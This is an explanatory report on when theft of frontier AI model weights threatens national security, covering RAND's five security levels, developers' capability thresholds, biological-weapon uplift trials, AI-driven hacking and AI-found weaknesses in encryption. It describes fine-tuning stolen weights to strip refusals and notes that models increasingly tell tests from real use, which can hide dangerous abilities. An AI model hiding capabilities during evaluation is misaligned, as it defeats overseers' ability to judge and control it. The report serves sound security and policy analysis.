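# When Theft of a Frontier AI Model Becomes a National Security Problem

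## Model weights, attackers and security levels

The AI models behind today's chatbots and software agents are stored as files of numbers called weights. A model multiplies and adds these numbers to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the results. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

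A frontier model is one whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of its time, whether or not it has been released. The companies that build the strongest models mostly keep the weights to themselves, and a theft would cost them money. Since about 2023, researchers, AI companies and governments have argued over how capable a model must be before its theft damages national security.

### What a thief gains

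Much of the vocabulary of this argument comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organization RAND (2024) on what it would take to protect weights from attackers of different strengths. The report focuses on weights rather than other secrets because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, including computing, data and engineering talent. Computing alone cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all these costs, and Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, put the saving at hundreds of millions of dollars or more in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

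The thief still needs the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and the computing power to run it. The architecture is a small obstacle because many employees know it and an expert may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Running the model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated the cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The estimate is out of date, and agents that work for hours use far more tokens per task than the chatbots of 2024 did, but the thief still pays only to run the model.

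Hardware affects how much a thief can do with a stolen model more than whether the thief can use it. Frontier weights take up terabytes, more than a single AI chip can hold in memory, so running even one copy requires a group of chips working together. A criminal gang might rent enough chips to run a few copies, while a state with its own data centers could run thousands. Several of the arguments about strategic loss depend on that difference.

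Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear, because they contain only one model as it was at the date of the theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares them with stolen training methods. Weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. Training methods can't be run on their own, but a thief with chips, data and engineers can apply them to one generation of models after another.

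Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA say China-based companies are doing this to American frontier models.

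### What the developer loses control of

Users of a closed model reach it through a website or a programming interface. According to the NTIA, a US government agency, they submit inputs and receive outputs but never handle the weights. Most safeguards depend on this arrangement. The developer can screen inputs and outputs with separate filters, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse, close accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. It does all of this on its own machines, so a thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids these safeguards.

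Stolen weights do retain one kind of safeguard, the training that developers give their models to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which means giving it a further, much shorter round of training, until it no longer refuses. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. According to the paper, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can at best make the process tedious.

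The developer also cannot take the stolen model back. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open release leaves no central point from which to observe how people use the model and no way to retract it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment drawing on experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies, expect similar risks from stolen weights, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A company that plans to publish a model can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model does after hostile fine-tuning, and withhold it if the results are bad. A company that plans to keep a model closed has less reason to take these precautions. Theft is milder than publication in one respect, though, because a thief may have good reasons not to share the model with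 anyone.

How such a theft would play out can only be forecast. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier identified one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model permanently leaving its developer's control, but these were leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

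### Five attackers, five levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. The team then identified 38 kinds of attack that could help an attacker reach the weights, from simple password theft to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated how feasible each one was for each class. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

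| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but real access |
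| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The jump from the fourth row to the fifth matters most here. Attackers in the fifth row have ten times as many people, a hundred times as much money, and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type ones. So a company that wants to know whether SL4 is enough has to guess how highly a foreign government would prioritize stealing its model.

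RAND is also more cautious in its claims about the higher levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly make that claim. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, so the upper levels are best read as informed judgment. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. In December 2026, security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

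State-level protection, meaning SL4 or SL5, is expensive and also restricts how a developer can work. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security and for keeping weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a cross-industry task force, adds a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. This makes large files slow to steal, since a terabyte takes about three months to transfer at one megabit per second. But the limit also hinders the developer's own engineers and may rule out training a model across several sites at once.

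Nobody would accept such burdens for a model that did not need them, and RAND deliberately left open which models do. The levels describe how much protection a set of measures is likely to provide, but someone else has to decide how much a given model needs.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

AI companies have tried to make that decision in advance by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or a government requires stronger safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties these thresholds to particular safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer committing to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul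 in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

Most of the frameworks cover weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and some form of autonomous behavior. They differ in their thresholds and in what developers are expected to do when a model reaches one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's framework had two tiers. It called for safeguards and security controls for "High" models, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For "Critical" models, which could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, it called for a halt to further development until the protections caught up. Anthropic used numbered safety levels, with separate standards for deployment and security.

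Deployment safeguards protect against a company's own customers. Security has to protect against thieves, who were never customers and who leave those safeguards behind when they take the model. A company that sets a threshold for security therefore has to judge the model as if it had no deployment safeguards. The company also has to set the threshold itself. Thiergart and colleagues apply their standard to "covered models", which are models that pass whatever thresholds the developer has designated as requiring SL5.

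Developers run evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. They cannot test the feared event directly, so they use stand-ins such as expert-level questions, simulated tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of the model. Some developers set an alert below the threshold, so that a model that triggers it gets closer study or stronger safeguards before it reaches the dangerous level. The results are rarely conclusive, and a company may act as though a model has crossed a threshold because it can no longer show otherwise. In 2025, several companies announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed, and they strengthened safeguards as a precaution.

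Evaluations can also underestimate a model's abilities. Failing to find an ability does not show that it is absent, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. A thief can also retrain the model, so tests of the well-behaved version that customers use may reveal little about what the same weights could do after a hostile intelligence service has retrained them for a few weeks.

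### Commercial loss and strategic loss

Stealing a model's weights can cause a commercial loss, a strategic loss, or both. A commercial loss falls on the developer and its investors, who lose sales or their lead to a competitor that didn't pay to develop the model. This happens, for example, when a foreign company uses the weights to power a cheaper chatbot. A strategic loss changes what a hostile state or group can do to others. A foreign military could use the same weights to break into another country's power grid, harming people who never had any dealings with the developer. The question is how capable a model must be before its theft causes a strategic loss as well as a commercial one.

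The answer affects who should pay for protection. A company has reason to spend on security up to the value of what it could lose, and anything beyond that needs a public justification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important task in the field. The paper also recommends public investment in security that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI companies, and they disclose that the firm may profit from the recommendations. The ranking shows what informed people worry about, but does not establish that the theft of any particular model would be a strategic loss. Lisa Thiergart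 of the SL5 task force explained the worry more clearly in a 2025 talk, *Security*, arguing that the lost intellectual property does less damage than the removal of safety measures and the developer's loss of control over who uses the model and for what.

There are four proposals for when the theft of a model becomes strategic. The first is when the model can materially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The second is when it gives its holder serious new power to break into other people's computer systems. The third is when AI systems can do much or all of the work of developing better AI, and Thiergart and colleagues chiefly had this use in mind for their standard. The fourth and broadest is when possessing the model would shift the economic or military balance between states.

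Dissenters hold that theft is still mainly a commercial loss, because rivals can build, distill or download something nearly as good. They can cite Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026), which reports Anthropic's own finding that the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 can hack at the level of Anthropic's Mythos. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about whether to judge a theft by what the thief could do with the model or by how much it adds to what the thief already has.

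## Biological and chemical weapons help as the line

In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security around the weights of a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make biological or chemical weapons. Companies usually call this category of risk CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Most of the argument concerns biology, since a disease can keep spreading after an attack. Anthropic's first filters on Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

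### The case for drawing the line here

Making a biological weapon is slow and error-prone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which draws on talks with biosecurity specialists, describes work that requires both knowledge and skill and often includes one or more bottleneck steps. Anthropic expects a model to help mainly by coaching someone through that work over a long period and many exchanges, and much less by supplying single facts that anyone can look up.

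A customer who wants such coaching has to get past Anthropic's filters, called classifiers, repeatedly without having the account closed. A thief would have what Anthropic calls "persistent and unfettered access", which a long project needs.

Anthropic's current products show how much depends on these outer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to anyone. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. Anyone who copied the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos, and could fine-tune away any remaining refusals.

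A group planning a single attack also needs little computing hardware, because it mostly needs one copy of the model to answer its questions. The possible harm is still very large. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, though the company calls this scenario inherently uncertain.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that a theft or leak of a model with this ability could be highly damaging because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build. The company is less concerned about models that help with hacking, because it expects automated defenses to reduce some of the damage. A software company can release a patch overnight, but a vaccine must first be designed, tested and manufactured.

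If all these premises hold, the theft is a strategic loss. The doubtful one is that current models help enough with biological or chemical weapons to matter.

### Two thresholds and a precautionary decision

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for these weapons. Under its September 2026 wording, a model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 when it can do the job of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's February report associates known weapons with individuals or small groups with limited resources, and novel weapons with moderately resourced actors, such as teams with expert backing.

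The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) announced new wording for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that it now covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts that as the main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. For example, a team that already has its experts might use a model to work through many more ideas than it could alone, and it is unclear whether the new wording would count that.

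The May 2025 decision concerned an earlier version of the first threshold. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safely below it but noted some improvement on stand-in tasks related to weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. The other evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 includes trials that tested the model's help with acquiring biological weapons, probing by experts, long written virology tasks, and sets of questions and computer exercises in molecular biology.

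Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter set of deployment and security standards, while it was still evaluating whether the model needed them, and it kept open the option of returning to the weaker set. It said it moved early to have the protections ready before a model required them and to learn from running them. The decision is therefore good evidence that it had become hard to show a model was safe, but much weaker evidence that Opus 4 would have helped anyone build a weapon.

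### What trials on paper can show

Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. To measure it, researchers give one group a model and the internet and another group only the internet, then compare the results. In the cheaper kind of trial, participants write plans or answer questions without making anything, so researchers can ask about the dangerous subject itself and repeat the trial with each new model.

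Tests without lab work now show much larger gains from AI than the first trials did. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students on designing biological threats. With AI, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 6.9. The study used eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a science background worked on the written questions for two months, and 47 people with technical training and some programming experience did the coding tasks, typically one each. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. They also did worse than the models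 did alone, so they did not get the full benefit of the models' abilities.

AI also helps trained biologists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of 33 PhD-level biologists on virology and on protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Participants with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37, a statistically significant difference, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

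The main weakness of written trials is that someone who gets two-thirds of a protocol right earns two-thirds of the marks, while in a laboratory one wrong step can ruin the whole attempt. These trials show whether a model can fill gaps in a person's knowledge, but not whether the person could carry out the plan, notice that something had gone wrong and recover.

### What happened in the laboratory

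By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful lab work, and earlier studies of the question had been small. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants, and its results slightly favored AI but were not statistically significant.

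*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run at the research organization Active Site in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

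The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

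The main result is weak evidence because so few participants finished. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Together, the data suggest that these models help modestly and make very large help unlikely, at least for beginners.

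Part of the explanation is how people used the models. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner could not easily notice. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image to the model. Heavier users did no better at growing cells than lighter ones, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much laboratory skill seems easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

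The trial is useful for judging the risk of theft because the models ran without their safety classifiers, which gave participants something close to what a thief would have. In other respects it probably understates the danger. A thief could fine-tune the model on biology, recruit someone with laboratory training and work for longer than eight weeks. The models are also old by now, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But participants also had an easier task than a thief would, because they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate steps into one project.

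Even a reliable figure for uplift would not show how many more attacks to expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the 2025 trial found fivefold uplift. The top of the range in the 2025 trial is roughly half that uplift. These forecasts are informed guesses, and Google DeepMind likewise called its estimates of harm for Gemini 3 Pro "highly uncertain", given the lack of historical and empirical data.

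### What Anthropic found in its 2026 models

Anthropic's judgments changed quickly during 2026. In February it held that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in producing novel weapons. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. It reached the same two conclusions for Claude Opus 5 and, in September, for Mythos 5.1, the latter "with some uncertainty".

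*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the most recent evidence, an exercise with Mythos 5.2 described in Anthropic's November system card. Participants had 16 hours to produce a research report on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and running computations, but poor at telling which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

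This is a striking gain in speed, but it is estimated from what graders and participants thought would have happened without the model, which is weaker evidence than a comparison group. The low feasibility scores matter more for CB-2, because a rare expert's contribution is judgment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the threshold but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have met it. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the verdict on Mythos 5.1, found that most of it depends on exercises with human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two might have changed the verdict.

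Anthropic treats its strongest models as past the threshold for known weapons but says they have not passed it for novel ones, though it is less confident of this than it was at the start of the year.

### Who gains from the model and who could steal it

How much protection a model needs depends on which thieves would become more dangerous by having it, so a dangerous model may not need protection against the world's best intelligence services. Both companies that have published their reasoning concluded that a model's ability to help with known weapons did not require state-level protection.

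Anthropic designed the ASL-3 security standard mainly to stop thieves other than states. It covers activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". A government capable of such a targeted theft presumably has its own weapons scientists or could get them.

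Google DeepMind similarly sets its threshold at models that give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. It recommends "Security level 2+" for these models. This level builds on RAND's SL2, which is meant to stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, including background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the policy research group GovAI, describes the change as especially valuable now that more people recognize insiders as a serious risk.

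Some of these weapons are difficult to defend against, which argues for strong security. Google DeepMind's recommendation gives more weight to its view that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be a serious threat to steal it, even at the level of RAND's third class of attacker, which includes crime syndicates. By contrast, the company recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers. It describes all these levels as minimums for the whole field and says that its actual security may be higher. It would consider lowering the recommended levels if comparable models were already public with weaker protection.

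The argument holds if the thief is also the eventual user, but they may be different people. A state with no interest in biological weapons might steal a frontier model for its economic or military value and then guard its copy badly. It might also pass a copy to an allied group, or one of its employees might sell one. The model could then reach people who could never have broken into Google. The leak of Meta's model in 2023 showed that one copy outside the developer's control can lead to many more. It is hard to say how likely this is with a stolen frontier model, because a state that has gone to great trouble to get one has good reason to keep it to itself.

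Skill at hacking doesn't imply skill at making weapons, and a government may find it easier to hire hackers or bribe an employee than to build a biological program from nothing. A stolen model could give such a government some of the expertise it lacks. The most capable cyber powers are less worrying, partly because they already have more expertise and partly because a contagious weapon would threaten their own populations.

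These objections justify more caution than SL2+ provides, and a developer that takes the risk of onward copying seriously has a reason to protect even a CB-1 model against states. But the reason is indirect, because it depends on a state stealing the model and then losing control of it or giving it away, and on someone else then succeeding in the laboratory. The evidence on that last step is not very alarming, at least for beginners using 2025 models.

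CB-2 is different because the people who benefit are already capable. Anthropic left targeted state programs out of ASL-3 because it expected that its models would not make such actors meaningfully more dangerous. Its June 2026 statement that an unsafeguarded Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors puts that expectation in doubt. "Well-resourced" may mean a private team with expert backing, and a mature state program might still gain little. But trained people do seem to see some use in these models. *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, which it could do because they were using its servers. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological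 Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among those caught.

A laboratory trial could help show whether such people gain enough to justify state-level protection. No published trial appears to have tested trained biologists doing lab work with and without a frontier model, so the evidence is thinnest for the group whose gains matter most to this question.

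## Offensive cyber capability as the line

A government that steals a model for its knowledge of biology still needs a laboratory and skilled staff, but hacking requires neither. The team that broke into the developer's network already has the skills to use a hacking model, and the model can do much of the work itself because hacking takes place on computers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind could argue that strong states would gain little from a model that helps with known biological weapons, but that argument is harder to make about cyber offense.

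### Why a state would want the model

Most software contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider take control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so called because the maker has had no days to fix it. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Intelligence agencies collect zero-days and keep some of them secret for use against foreign targets. The US government has a formal procedure for deciding which to keep, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes it as built to weigh secrecy against safety.

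A collection of zero-days shrinks over time. Each use risks exposing the flaw, and the software's maker may find and fix it anyway. A model that could find new flaws and write the exploits would replace lost zero-days on demand, for the cost of running it. Whoever has the model could also point it at the software that a particular ministry or power company uses. A state with large data centers could run many copies and search many products for flaws at once.

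The thief could start using the model for attacks immediately, and the developer could not monitor this because the copy would run on someone else's machines. If the developer never discovers the theft, the eventual victims have no particular reason to expect an attack.

States have lost cyber weapons before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already released a fix for the Windows flaw that one of the tools exploited, but a few weeks later the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers without the fix. Unlike that fixed set of tools, a stolen model could keep producing new ones.

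All this assumes a model good enough to find flaws that skilled people have missed in well-defended software. Until recently, no model clearly was.

### What the models of 2026 can do

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, traced AI's progress at finding software flaws for a US congressional subcommittee in June. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In spring 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the leading models of the time to find 15 zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in open-source software. That summer, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

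Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. It was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws on its own. It also scored 93% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering where the leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview to trusted security practitioners through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. OpenAI runs a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. Both programs depend on the developer controlling who uses the model, so theft of the weights would defeat their purpose.

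At the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meserole reports that a version of the model solved one of the institute's complex cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. It also had the highest success rate per token across various tasks that models performed on their own. This efficiency matters to a thief, who pays for every token. But success in a simulation is weaker evidence of what the model could do against a real network whose staff are watching for intruders.

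Meserole mainly argues that none of this was a sudden jump. Early in 2025, researchers forecast that the top SWE-bench Verified score would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year, and Mythos Preview scored only six points above that forecast. But the test measures software engineering, and hacking may improve at a different rate. The zero-day counts also come from separate projects that used different tools, so they show the direction of progress better than its speed. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other large AI companies, which have some interest in presenting their products as unsurprising.

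Even if Meserole is right that progress is steady, it can still lead to a strategic asset. Steady progress makes it harder to say which model first became one, and it gives developers less excuse for not having security ready in time.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds for cyber capability. A "High" model removes the bottlenecks that limit large operations, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A "Critical" model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a goal. The Critical definition roughly describes what a state would want to steal.

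OpenAI later had to apply that threshold to Astra, a model it was about to release. The company slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. As with Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons, being unable to rule out a capability is only weak evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Ruling it out is difficult partly because the tests have become too easy. Meserole told Congress that many models now score so highly on public cyber benchmarks that the results no longer show whether a new model is better than the last.

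OpenAI eventually released Astra, and by November 2026 an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use. OpenAI was presumably satisfied with the model as customers receive it, but that does not show how damaging a theft of the unprotected weights would be. The delay also did not make theft less likely, because a model held back from release is still on the company's computers, where only the company's security keeps thieves away.

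### The weaknesses in encryption

The strongest evidence that a model can produce something of strategic value came in December 2026, and it concerned mathematics more than software. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that others may be listening to. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that would take far too long to solve. One common method, RSA, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and another uses elliptic curves. Similar methods produce digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements, called post-quantum standards, based on different mathematics.

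News coverage confused two sets of findings. On November 30, Anthropic published research by unreleased Claude models on a theoretical attack against two of the post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers concluded the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. The government's warning two days later was about other findings, which the companies had disclosed privately.

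On December 2, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that AI companies had told the government about findings that weaken some of the encryption people now rely on, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The same day, NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off, though the agencies did not explain the difference.

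Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the government's call that day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher, as saying such a warning from the NSA is "quite rare".

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the warning referred to their findings. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had also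 "tightened security around our most capable models", which is the clearest public sign that they considered theft part of the problem.

Neither the agencies nor the companies named an affected algorithm, so outsiders had to guess. Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, collected several of the guesses:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
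- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone may have found a way to attack common elliptic curves without a quantum computer.
- The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

To a cryptographer, an attack that beats the best known method can count as a break even if nobody could run it in practice. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the government's encryption warnings. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, the experts Geller (2026) consulted likewise saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

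### What reporters added

The details about China and a request to stop work come from reporters, mostly through unnamed sources, and do not appear in the public statements. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on December 6 that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. By this account, the discussions had been going on since the summer, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. It was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption.

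Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, adds details about the pause from two people familiar with the matter, who said all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and a first look at any significant code-breaking results. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its requests for comment.

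OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming the government's role on the record. On a podcast, he called research into code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". His comments support the reports that officials were deciding how the companies should handle the work. Only Axios has reported the fear of Chinese theft. Its report is plausible because a spy agency would worry about a rival obtaining such research, but nobody has named the officials or described any attempt to steal it.

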